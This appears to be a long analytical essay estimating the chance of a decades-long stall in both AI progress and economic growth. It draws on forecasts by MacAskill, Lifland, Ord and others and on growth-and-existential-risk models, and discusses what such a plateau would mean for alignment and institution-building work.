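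Productivity matters more as a sign of whether AI developers can keep raising money. Furman guesses that AI has raised American output by about 0.5 percent, which would be worth roughly $150 billion a year in an economy of about $30 trillion. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest almost five times that amount in 2026. Their data centres will last for several years and also serve customers abroad, so this doesn't mean the companies will lose money. But investors are paying mostly for benefits that have not arrived yet. If productivity is still weak in several years, they will be more likely to cut funding, even if the models are still improving.

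## How likely a multi-decade plateau is

In 2022, two writers estimated the probability of stagnation, and one estimate was seven times the other. Neither writer estimated the probability of a plateau, which also requires AI to stall. Most of their disagreement comes from different views about AI, so the estimates are still a useful starting point.

### MacAskill's 35 percent and Lifland's 5 percent

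In the end notes to *What We Owe The Future*, his book on the long-term future, William MacAskill sketched four paths for the world economy up to 2100. He gave a 35 percent chance to growth slowing towards stagnation and a 30 percent chance to growth speeding up, perhaps because of AI. He gave a 25 percent chance to growth continuing at 2 to 4 percent a year and a 10 percent chance to a catastrophe that kills billions. He called the uncertainty extraordinary and expected to disagree with several of the numbers by the time the book appeared.

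The forecaster Eli Lifland reviewed the book and put the chance of stagnation at 5 percent. Five members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group that recruits people with good track records, gave estimates ranging from 1 to 10 percent, and their pooled estimate was also 5 percent. Lifland was one of the five, so the two results aren't independent.

Each estimate splits into two parts:

P(stagnation) = P(no transformative AI by 2100) × P(stagnation, given no transformative AI)

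MacAskill gave no probability for transformative AI. Lifland inferred about 33 percent by adding two of MacAskill's estimates, 3 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI and 30 percent for faster growth.

| | MacAskill | Lifland | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI by 2100 | 67% | 20% | 3.4 |
| Stagnation, given that | 52% | 25% | 2.1 |
| Stagnation | 35% | 5% | 7 |

Combining Lifland's view of AI with MacAskill's view of everything else gives 10 percent (0.20 × 0.52). Combining MacAskill's view of AI with Lifland's view of everything else gives 17 percent (0.67 × 0.25). Their different views about AI explain about 62 percent of the gap between their estimates on a logarithmic scale (ln 3.35 / ln 7).

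Most of the remaining gap concerns research. MacAskill argued that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800 without raising the growth rate. Lifland accepts the rise in effort but suspects that the statistics miss much of the resulting progress. Lifland finds it plausible that true productivity growth has risen 5-fold to 50-fold, but a 50-fold rise would require an implausible amount of unmeasured growth.

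Lifland also thinks that if stagnation loomed, some country would try human cloning or genetic enhancement to produce more gifted people. MacAskill has since pointed to evidence against this, although he was making a different argument. He said that scientists have been able to clone humans for some time, but the world has chosen not to. China jailed He Jiankui for producing gene-edited twins. Even if a country broke the taboo, the children would need about 25 years to become researchers, so cloning might end a long stagnation but could hardly prevent one of twenty years.

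Both estimates have two weaknesses. First, they concern total world output, which can slow just because the population stops growing. If output per person grows by 2 percent a year and population by 1 percent, ending population growth cuts total growth from 3 to 2 percent while incomes rise as fast as before. Second, they treat transformative AI and stagnation as alternatives, but one could follow the other. For example, the world could stagnate for forty years before transformative AI arrived in 2090.

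MacAskill's figure is also out of date. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he said he had "really changed" his view on AI timelines. He now takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. If he adopted Lifland's 80 percent for transformative AI and changed nothing else, his estimate for stagnation would fall to 10 percent. He thinks the best argument for delay is that governments with similar cultures might hold AI back through many small restrictions, much as they did with cloning. But he expects pressure against them to build as the technology gets cheaper, until some country gives in.

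### Present timelines and their late tails

A plateau that begins around 2030 or later can last twenty years only if transformative AI has not arrived by 2050. The probability in a forecast that it arrives after 2050 therefore matters more here than the forecast's median.

Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that experts disagree too much for anyone to hold a narrow forecast. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which leaves a 10 percent chance that it takes more than a century. If the later half of his distribution follows a log-normal curve, the chance of no transformative AI by 2050 is about 34 percent.

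The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that beats 90 percent of professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts put the chance of AGI at 25 percent by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying by 80 percent gives an overall chance of 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

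| Forecast | What has to arrive | Median | Chance it has not arrived by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | Just over 10% |
| Toby Ord, 2026 | AI that doubles the rate of progress | 2038 | About 34% |
| Ege Erdil, 2025 | AI that can do all remote work | 2045 | Under 50% |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, as defined above | Late 2050s | 60% |

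Part of the spread comes from differences in the thresholds. The forecasting site Metaculus is towards the early end. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, reports that the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. One reason was that the first reasoning models improved greatly at mathematics and programming but not at tasks such as booking a flight.

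In 2026 some of the best-known forecasts moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI that can replace all of a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

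That update relies heavily on METR's study of Anthropic, which the team took to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of a speed-up of that size by November was less than 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of the team's model. If the true figure is near the low end of METR's range, much of the reason for the update would disappear. The team also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Its forecast is a good reason to put more weight on the next few years, but it is less informative about what happens after 2050 if those years disappoint.

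Recent track records favour forecasts of faster progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The expert panel's 60 percent for 2050 is therefore probably too high, especially since the panel answered before the wave of mathematical results later in the year. However, 18 months is a short test of the ability to forecast decades ahead.

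### Why a late date is not a stall

Transformative AI could take until 2060 even if AI improved every year. Suppose it required a hypothetical score of 294 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), 120 points above the best models of November 2026. At the older pace of 6 points a year, AI would take twenty years to reach that score without ever stalling. Nobody knows what score transformative AI would actually require, which is one reason forecasts have long tails.

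People who expect similar benchmark scores can also disagree about timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil. Erdil thinks benchmarks are less informative about how close AI is to doing human jobs, so his longer timelines do not imply that he expects a stall.

In 2025 Erdil estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people can do remotely. If revenue at Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, kept growing at its long-run rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But fast-growing industries usually slow down. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, and after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. Erdil therefore expected AI revenue growth to fall by about 30 percent with each doubling, which is one reason his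 median is twenty years away. In his forecast AI keeps improving and spreading throughout, and he put the chance of fully automating remote work within ten years at 30 percent.

Surveys can mislead in the same way. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 39 percent and superforecasters gave it 45 percent. But none of the three scenarios describes a stall. Even in the slow one, AI improves steadily from 2025, when the survey began, and can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.

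So a plateau is at most as likely as having no transformative AI by 2050, and it could be far less likely. Wiblin thinks 2028 to 2032 may be decisive, because he too expects AI's inputs to grow more slowly afterwards. If AGI has not arrived by then, he expects a "slower grind" driven by new chip factories and better chips. He still thinks AGI would almost certainly come eventually.

### Technologies that levelled off

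Some technologies have stopped advancing for decades. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since. Astronauts last walked on the Moon in 1972. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen since the 1990s.

In each case, engineers could have continued, but buyers or governments were no longer willing to pay for further progress. Concorde used several times as much fuel per passenger as a large subsonic jet, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. NASA received more than 4 percent of the federal budget at the height of the Moon programme and now receives less than half a percent.

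People remember these examples because they levelled off, so they can't give a base rate. A fair count would also include computer chips, solar panels and DNA sequencing, which kept improving for decades. The stalled examples are more useful for identifying what makes a stall likely. A technology seems most vulnerable when each further advance costs much more than the last and few customers would pay for it.

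AI has the first weakness, since the cost of the largest training runs has been rising more than threefold a year. It may partly have the second. Wiblin notes that Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored within a point or two of the company's best model on most tasks for a quarter of the price, and that many people preferred it. If most customers settled for cheaper models, developers might struggle to pay for better ones. Airlines made a similar choice, and their aircraft fly no faster than those of the 1960s but carry passengers far more cheaply.

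That kind of stall would probably happen in a growing economy. Wiblin also reports that the cost of matching OpenAI's late-2024 result on a reasoning test fell from $4,500 to $11 per question in a year. If the best models stopped improving but their price kept falling like that, many more firms could afford to use them. So the comparison with aircraft makes an AI stall more plausible, but it doesn't make a multi-decade plateau much more likely.

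### Hanson's innovation pause

In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, on Overcoming Bias, George Mason University economist Robin Hanson forecasts an economic decline and a pause in innovation, including AI, that begin in about 40 years and last several centuries. He expects population to recover only when small, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, have grown large enough. He sees only an "off chance" of human-level AI before the pause.

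Hanson assumes that innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, on Overcoming Bias, he supposes that the economy keeps growing for 30 years and then shrinks forever. A shrinking economy produces a finite amount in total, so only a finite amount of innovation remains. He expresses that amount as the time a growing economy would take to produce it.

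Suppose one economy doubles every D years and the other halves every H years, both from the same starting size. Over T years the growing economy produces D × (2^(T/D) − 1) / ln 2, and the shrinking one eventually produces H / ln 2. Setting the two equal gives

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

Hanson uses the recent doubling time of 23.9 years for D and lets population set the rate of decline.

| Children per woman | Years for the economy to halve (H) | Years of innovation left (30 + T) |
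|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 | 58 |
| 1.48 | 60 | 73 |
| 1.68 | 120 | 92 |

The starting date of the decline matters about as much as the fertility rate. Hanson's figure of 30 years is consistent with Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick's forecast that population will peak around 2056. If the economy kept growing until the 2080s, when the United Nations expects population to peak, every figure in the last column would rise by about 30 years.

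In Overcoming Bias' *Shrinking Economies Don’t Innovate*, Hanson also argues that a decline would be hard to reverse. Firms now invest in large, expensive systems because a growing market spreads the cost over more customers, and he argues that a shrinking market would discourage such investment. He concludes that the world will probably never find the solutions it hasn't found before the decline.

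Hanson's mechanism is plausible, but his conclusion about AI is much harder to defend. In his central case, the world still has 73 years' worth of innovation to build human-level AI. Ord's distribution, extended in the same way as before, gives about a 14 percent chance that transformative AI takes longer than 73 years. The expert panel gives a 20 percent chance that AGI won't arrive by 2100. On either forecast, human-level AI will probably arrive before the pause, and Hanson accepts that it would let growth continue by replacing the missing people if it were cheap enough. His argument is better evidence about what would happen without such AI than about whether it will arrive.

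### An estimate from three inputs

The chance of a plateau this century, before transformative AI arrives, is the product of three probabilities:

P(plateau) = P(no transformative AI by 2050) × P(stagnation, given that) × P(AI stall, given both)

The economic stagnation and the AI stall must overlap for at least twenty years. For this calculation, "barely improve" means gaining less than one point a year on the ECI. At that rate, the best models would gain less in twenty years than they recently gained in eighteen months.

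For the first input, 30 percent is a reasonable central value. It is slightly below the 34 percent that Ord's distribution implies, because AI has since progressed faster than most forecasters expected. Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast supports a low value of 10 percent, and the expert panel supports a high value of 60 percent.

The second input ranges from Lifland's 25 percent to MacAskill's 52 percent. The central value is 35 percent, slightly below the midpoint, because transformative AI arriving between 2050 and 2100 could still prevent a later stagnation. Multiplying the first two inputs gives about a 10 percent chance of stagnation without transformative AI (0.30 × 0.35).

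Karger and colleagues provide a rough check. Economists' combined forecasts gave a 10 percent chance that American output would grow by less than 0.73 percent a year between 2025 and 2029. Five weak years are much more likely than twenty, because one bad recession can cause them. But ageing and falling fertility will slow growth more after 2030. Overall, this suggests that 35 percent is more likely too high than too low.

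The third input has the least evidence. AI could stall for decades in a stagnant economy if governments restricted it and kept the restrictions in place (perhaps 10 percent), if investors abandoned it and later attempts to revive it also failed (10 percent), or if both hardware and software reached limits that researchers couldn't overcome (5 percent). These figures are judgements, and they add up to 25 percent. Computing kept improving through the slow growth after 1973, and AI research continued through both AI winters, which is some reason not to go much higher.

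Multiplying the central values gives

0.30 × 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 2.6 percent

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the other two at their central values.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Chance of a plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI by 2050 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.9% to 5.3% |
| Stagnation, given that | 25% | 35% | 50% | 1.9% to 3.8% |
| AI stall, given both | 10% | 25% | 50% | 1.1% to 5.3% |

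The estimate is most sensitive to the date of transformative AI, which changes it sixfold when varied across its range. The chance of an AI stall changes it fivefold, and the chance of stagnation only twofold. Studying AI is therefore a better way to improve the estimate than studying the future of productivity.

The chance of a plateau ranges from about 0.25 percent with all three inputs at their low values to 15 percent with all three at their high values. The high figure is less than half of MacAskill's 35 percent for stagnation alone. Applying the same 25 percent chance of an AI stall to the two estimates from 2022 gives about 9 percent for MacAskill's 35 percent and a little over 1 percent for Lifland's 5 percent.

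The calculation also depends on how strictly one defines a stall. If a gain of 3 points a year, half the older pace, counted as a stall, the third input might be 40 percent instead of 25, and the chance of a plateau would be about 4 percent. Someone persuaded by the November forecasts, however, might see only a 5 percent chance that transformative AI won't arrive by 2050. With the other inputs unchanged, the chance of a plateau would then be about 0.4 percent.

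## How long a plateau could last, and what it would do to the risk of catastrophe

The 2.6 percent estimate covers every plateau of at least twenty years, whether it ends after thirty years or ten thousand. The length of a plateau matters because a world that stops advancing keeps the weapons it already has. William MacAskill worries about stagnation largely because he thinks it could last for many centuries.

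### Why MacAskill expects a long stagnation

MacAskill sees reason for optimism because a stagnation ends as soon as one country restarts sustained technological progress. If the world contains many societies with different cultures and institutions, one of them will probably do so.

He gives three reasons why this might not happen. Much of the world already shares one culture, which has drawn in some religious groups that used to have many children. If that culture turned against science, few outlier societies might be left, especially under a world government. A falling population would also make a restart harder, because an outlier society would have fewer people to do the research. Finally, repeated catastrophes could undo each recovery.

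MacAskill illustrates the effect of a small chance of a very long stagnation. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that it lasts 200 years and a 10 percent chance that it lasts 10,000. The expected length is

0.90 × 200 + 0.10 × 10,000 = 180 + 1,000 = 1,180 years

The unlikely case accounts for 85 percent of the expected length. If that case's probability were 2 percent instead of 10, the expected length would fall to 396 years.

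### Ways out

Eli Lifland expects a stagnation to last 600 years on average and puts the chance of it lasting 10,000 years or more at less than 2 percent. Lifland thinks cultures still differ a good deal, and for a stagnation to last that long, they would have to become alike and stay alike for millennia. A stagnant world would also lack the technology to enforce uniformity. Schliesser points out a tension in MacAskill's book, which describes the present both as a time of competing moral worldviews and as one of cultural homogeneity.

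A long stagnation is much less likely if societies act independently. Suppose each society has a 10 percent chance of restarting growth in any century. The chance that ten independent societies all fail for a thousand years is about 1 in 38,000 (0.9^100). If the whole world behaves as one society, the chance is 35 percent (0.9^10). But even a single global culture would almost certainly restart growth within 10,000 years at that rate. For a stagnation to have a 10 percent chance of lasting that long, something would have to hold the chance of a restart down to about 2.3 percent a century for hundreds of generations.

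High-fertility groups could eventually reverse a fall in population. Charles Jones, whose population model MacAskill relies on, named this as one way the model could fail, along with medical advances that stop people dying. A group of one million people that doubles every 25 years reaches one billion in about 250 years. If a fifth of each generation leaves for the wider culture, it takes about 370 years, and if half leave, the group never grows. This gives some support to MacAskill's point about a shared culture, and the groups that resist that culture best may also be the least interested in research.

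Cloning or genetic enhancement could add researchers sooner if some country broke the taboo against them. Lifland thinks repeated catastrophes are the most plausible cause of a very long stagnation, but that refuges and recovery plans would then help more than efforts to keep technology advancing.

A plateau should usually be shorter than the stagnations MacAskill has in mind, because it ends as soon as either AI or the economy recovers. Investors stayed away for about ten years in the first AI winter and about twenty-five in the second. A ban on AI could last longer, but one powerful country could end it. Only hard limits on both hardware and software could hold AI back indefinitely.

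With so little evidence, one rough rule is to assume that a plateau always has a 50 percent chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. Of the plateaus that reach 20 years, half would pass 40 years, about 10 percent would reach 200, 3 percent would reach 600, and 0.2 percent would reach 10,000.

### The time of perils

A *time of perils* is a period in which humanity can destroy itself but cannot yet reliably protect itself. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the phrase, and the philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar argument. If we live in such a period, a plateau would prolong it.

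The hypothesis matters because a long future is likely only if the danger eventually falls. If the risk of extinction were 20 percent in every century forever, humanity could expect to survive four more full centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk would add only one more. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that pessimism about risk can therefore weaken the case for reducing it. If the danger ended after this century, removing this century's risk could save a future of almost any length.

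Economists often assume a 0.1 percent annual risk of catastrophe, a figure from Nicholas Stern's review of climate economics. Nobody has measured the true risk. The chance of at least one catastrophe in L years is 1 − (1 − annual risk)^L.

| Length | 0.01% a year | 0.1% a year | 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 100 years | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 200 years | 2% | 18% | 87% |
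| 600 years | 6% | 45% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 years | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Lifland estimates that MacAskill overrates the danger of stagnation about tenfold. Lifland puts the chance of stagnation at one-seventh of MacAskill's figure and divides the expected length by about 1.5 (7 × 1.5 ≈ 10). Using the 1,180-year length from MacAskill's example would make the difference fourteenfold.

But multiplying chance by length exaggerates the importance of very long stagnations, because humanity can go extinct only once. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year, MacAskill's example gives a 26 percent chance of catastrophe overall (0.90 × 18% + 0.10 × 100%). Lifland's 600-year average could mean a 2 percent chance of 10,000 years and about 408 years otherwise, which gives a 35 percent chance of catastrophe even though the expected stagnation is half as long. The main disagreement is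 about whether stagnation will happen at all.

If the risk of catastrophe during a plateau is 0.1 percent a year, the rough rule about length gives a 9 percent chance of catastrophe before the plateau ends. The chance of a plateau is 2.6 percent, so the chance of both is about 0.2 percent. With the plateau lengths in MacAskill's example, it is about 0.7 percent. Both combined figures include only the risk during the plateau and ignore any danger that the plateau postpones or prevents.

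### How growth could make the world safer

Growth creates dangerous technologies, but it also pays for protection against them. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, modelled an economy that produces both consumption goods and safety goods, such as better locks on nuclear weapons. The annual risk of catastrophe is

annual risk = k × C^p / H^q

where k is a constant, C is total consumption and H is the total output of safety goods. If p is larger than q, an economy that doubles in size without changing its priorities becomes more dangerous. Aschenbrenner considers this case likely, because both danger and safety efforts seem to have grown over the past century.

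As people get richer, they will give up more and more consumption to stay alive, provided that a 1 percent rise in consumption reduces the value of an extra dollar by more than 1 percent, which most evidence supports. This happens even if they care little about the distant future. Annual risk first rises and then falls, as pollution did in some countries that industrialised and grew rich. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve.

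In Aschenbrenner's main example, the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent today and rises for centuries before it falls, which gives humanity a 19.3 percent chance of long-term survival. If faster population growth speeds up the economy for thirty years, that chance increases to 20.8 percent, because the risk rises sooner but also falls sooner, and the total is lower. Slower growth has the opposite effect.

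A temporary slump makes survival more likely, however, if the economy later catches up fully. In another simulation, of a temporary boom, population grows by 2 percent a year for 40 years and then not at all for 40, ending where steady growth would have taken it. The boom adds danger without making anyone richer in the long run, and it lowers the chance of survival by 0.17 percentage points. By this reasoning, a plateau could slightly reduce the total risk if the economy quickly made up all the lost growth afterwards.

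The model's optimistic result is fragile. The model assumes that population grows by 1 percent a year forever, although world population will probably peak this century. Survival also requires (p − q)/q to be smaller than the ratio λ/β from the idea production function, because safety technology has to improve faster than the danger grows. In Aschenbrenner's example, p is 0.4 and q is 0.3, so (p − q)/q is one-third. If ideas get harder to find as quickly as Jones estimates, λ/β is also one-third, which puts the example exactly on the boundary where catastrophe becomes certain.

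### Time spent at each level of technology

A later paper with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), makes the argument simpler and more general. It distinguishes *state risk*, which comes from existing technologies, from *transition risk*, which comes from developing new ones. Nuclear arsenals are a state risk, while the first test of an unfamiliar and powerful AI system is a transition risk.

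Total state risk is the annual risk at each level of technology multiplied by the years spent there, summed over the levels. Suppose the world spends 50 years at an annual risk of 0.1 percent, then 50 years at 0.2 percent, and then becomes safe. The total is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.15), or 86 percent. Moving through both levels twice as fast halves the total and raises the chance of survival to 93 percent. Stopping forever at the first level avoids the more dangerous second one, but the total still reaches 0.15 after 150 years and keeps rising.

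Going backwards doesn't help either. If a disaster set the world back to 1924, the annual risk might fall, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. Repeated collapses, MacAskill's third route to a long stagnation, would therefore be especially dangerous.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then let a government trade consumption for safety. In their main simulation, doubling technology doubles the annual risk, while halving the share of potential income that people consume cuts it to a quarter. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same amount, the annual risk halves. Rich societies can give up potential consumption more easily. The annual risk starts at 0.1 percent today and peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points.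 Freezing technology for 40 years before growth resumed would lower it to about 62 percent (65% × e^(−0.04)).

The difference between 65 percent here and 19.3 percent in the earlier paper is a reason for caution about both figures. Each simulation starts with the same annual risk, and the result depends almost entirely on how high that risk later climbs and how soon it falls.

Even if technology keeps growing, it may grow too slowly to prevent a catastrophe. With the main simulation's parameters, survival is possible only if technology eventually grows faster than the fifth power of time. With constant research effort and Jones's β of 3, technology grows roughly as the cube root of time. Annual risk would then fall so slowly that a catastrophe would eventually be certain, though it might take many centuries. In this model, AI that can do research may be the only way for a world with a constant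 or shrinking population to become safe.

The certainty of catastrophe comes from the model, however, in which the annual risk never approaches zero unless technology keeps advancing fast enough. A stagnant world could still sign treaties, destroy weapons and spread existing vaccines. If such measures reduced an annual risk that started at 0.1 percent by a hundredth of its level each year, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening would be only about 10 percent.

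### When a stall is safer

The case for slower progress is strongest if most of the danger comes from new technology. Bostrom compares technological progress to drawing inventions from an urn, one of which might destroy humanity. If each of the next ten draws has a 1 percent chance of doing so, the total risk is about 10 percent whether the draws take ten years or a thousand. A temporary stall only postpones the risk, while stopping permanently after five draws would cut it to about 5 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that complete stagnation is the safest path if all risk comes from new inventions.

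Speed can also matter in itself, because slower growth lowers the total risk if running several dangerous experiments at once is riskier than running the same ones in sequence. In a newer version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that there may then be a best speed, but that it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. They add that the safest rate of growth "may easily be high".

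Their main results concern technology as a whole. A stall in AI alone holds back one technology, which could be good if AI is more dangerous than other technologies, or bad if AI would have provided defences against them. A multi-decade plateau holds back nearly all technologies, including vaccines and better detection of new diseases.

Some economists think AI is dangerous enough to justify great caution. In some of the cases in Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), society would do better never to build transformative AI. Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, as summarised in Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration*, also recommends caution for people who strongly dislike risk, because even infinite wealth might not justify a chance of extinction. He makes an exception for AI that would greatly lengthen lives. This caution rests on the assumption that extra consumption soon loses its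 value, which is also why richer societies spend more on safety in the two growth models.

The argument that wealth brings safety also depends on sensible policy. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objects in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. Rivalry between AI companies could have a similar effect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad enough policy could reverse their result. They also cite an estimate that the world spent only about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, though they think this greatly understates the relevant effort.

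A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises a different objection, that stagnation might be better than growth if risk is low today and the coming peak is very high. Suppose growth leaves humanity with a 10 percent chance of surviving the peak, while stagnation carries a risk of 0.01 percent a year. The stagnant world's chance of survival would stay above 10 percent for about 23,000 years. Growth would still be the only route to an even longer future, but it would be a very bad gamble for everyone alive before then.

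### Background risk against the risk from AI

If AI will eventually become transformative anyway, a plateau makes humanity safer only if it reduces the danger from AI by more than the risk of waiting. For a plateau of L years, the condition is

(1 − annual risk)^L × (1 − AI risk after the plateau) > 1 − AI risk without it

The answer depends heavily on AI risk, and the 2022 estimates of that risk differ widely. MacAskill put the chance of an AI takeover at 3 percent and implied a 33 percent chance of transformative AI, which means a 9 percent risk of takeover if transformative AI arrives. Lifland's figures were 35 and 80 percent, which imply a 44 percent risk. The table shows how low AI risk would have to be after the plateau for the wait to be worthwhile, assuming a background risk of 0.1 percent a year.

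| AI risk without a plateau | After 50 years | After 200 years | After 600 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (MacAskill) | Below 4% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 20% | Below 16% | Below 2% | Impossible |
| 44% (Lifland) | Below 41% | Below 31% | Impossible |

By Lifland's figures, a fifty-year plateau would make the world safer if it reduced AI risk by even a few percentage points, but by MacAskill's it would have to cut that risk by more than half. A 600-year plateau could not make the world safer under either set of figures.

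The extra time helps only if safety improves while AI does not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which policies and protective tools improve every year, however slowly technology advances. In that example, rushing ahead makes catastrophe certain. AI safety could be like this if researchers could learn most of what they need from existing models. If they can learn it only by studying more advanced systems, the danger will be much the same when progress resumes.

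The annual background risk could also rise during a plateau, even if no new technology appeared. AI models would keep the hacking skills they already have, and copies of them could become cheaper and spread to more people. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that a future without advanced AI is not very safe, and that a pause has its own risks because it makes stagnation more likely.

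The evidence favours a short AI stall over none if AI risk is above about 20 percent and safety research can make progress without better models. It favours continued progress if AI risk is only a few percent, or if the background risk is closer to 1 percent a year than to 0.1 percent. At 1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe over a fifty-year wait would be 39 percent, close to Lifland's estimate for AI itself.

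### Bostrom on permanent stagnation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he defines an existential risk as one that threatens to cause human extinction or to permanently and drastically destroy humanity's potential. Under permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never comes close to the highest physically possible levels of productivity and control over nature. It might level off, collapse without recovering, or collapse and recover repeatedly.

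Under this definition, only a permanent stagnation counts. One that ended after 10,000 years would not qualify, because most of the future would still lie ahead. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that standard, a 600-year delay does less harm than a 0.0001 percentage point increase in risk. A 600-year plateau does far more harm by prolonging exposure to risk, since an annual risk of 0.1 percent gives a 45 percent chance of catastrophe over that period.

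Bostrom's view also makes stopping forever much less appealing, even if all the danger comes from new technology, because humanity would avoid extinction but give up nearly everything it might have become. Someone who values a stable and comfortable civilisation more than a vastly larger one could reasonably disagree. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural disasters threaten humanity with extinction less than once in 870,000 years, so a stagnant world that had eliminated its man-made risks could last for a very long time.

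A permanent plateau is also extremely unlikely. If 0.2% of plateaus last 10,000 years, the chance of one that long is about 1 in 19,000 (2.6% × 0.2%), and even a plateau that long might end.

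## How a plateau would change the value of alignment, governance and other work

A plateau would give people decades to do work that they now have to rush or skip. The chance of one is about 2.6 percent, which is too small to dominate anyone's plans. It can still matter for work that takes a generation to produce results, or that people couldn't begin once a plateau had started.

### Weighting the possible timelines

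One rule covers every kind of work. A project's value is

sum over timelines of (probability of the timeline × good the project does there)

Suppose there are only three possible worlds. In the early world, transformative AI arrives within about five years. In the middle world, it arrives later, but AI never stalls for long. In the plateau world, AI and the economy both stall for decades. A donor is choosing between two projects. One is alignment research that would produce results quickly, where alignment research means trying to make AI systems do what people intend. The other is building institutions, such as a regulator with its own technical staff. These invented scores show how much good each project does in each world.

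| | Early | Middle | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast alignment research | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Institution-building | 1 | 6 | 8 |

If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the totals are

alignment: 0.50 × 10 + 0.45 × 4 + 0.05 × 1 = 6.85

institutions: 0.50 × 1 + 0.45 × 6 + 0.05 × 8 = 3.6

With probabilities of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35, alignment research scores 4.75 and institution-building 5.2, so the ranking flips.

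A plateau would have to be very likely to put institution-building first by itself. If the early and middle worlds keep their original ratio of 10 to 9, the chance of a plateau must reach about 35 percent, and even the most pessimistic inputs in the earlier estimate gave only 15 percent. The chance of the middle world matters more. If the chance of a plateau stays at 5 percent, institution-building ranks first once the chance of the early world falls below about 20 percent. Most of the case for slow work therefore comes from the chance that AI takes ten or twenty years rather than the chance that it stalls.

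The ranking shows where one more person or dollar does the most good. It doesn't mean everyone should do the top-ranked work, because the hundredth project of one kind usually achieves less than the first. If each doubling of effort did the amount of good in the table, the best split would be proportional to the totals. Alignment research would get 66 percent of the effort with the first set of probabilities and 48 percent with the second, a much smaller change than the reversed ranking suggests.

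The scores should also exclude any good that people could achieve just as well by starting later. A plateau lasts at least twenty years, so much of the work suited to one can wait until it begins. Suppose people who started building institutions five years into a stall could still do 6 of the 8 units of good. Starting now would then add only 2, and the second total for institutions would fall from 5.2 to 3.1, well below the total for alignment research. But it is hard to tell when a stall has begun, because one flat indicator, such as OpenAI's pretraining loss before 2026, is weak evidence.

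### Toby Ord on when to do the work

Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), gave several reasons to start work early and one main reason to delay it, which he called nearsightedness. People see distant threats poorly, so someone who spends a decade on AI safety may later find that they studied the wrong part of the problem, that others would have solved it anyway, or that newer tools make it easy. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

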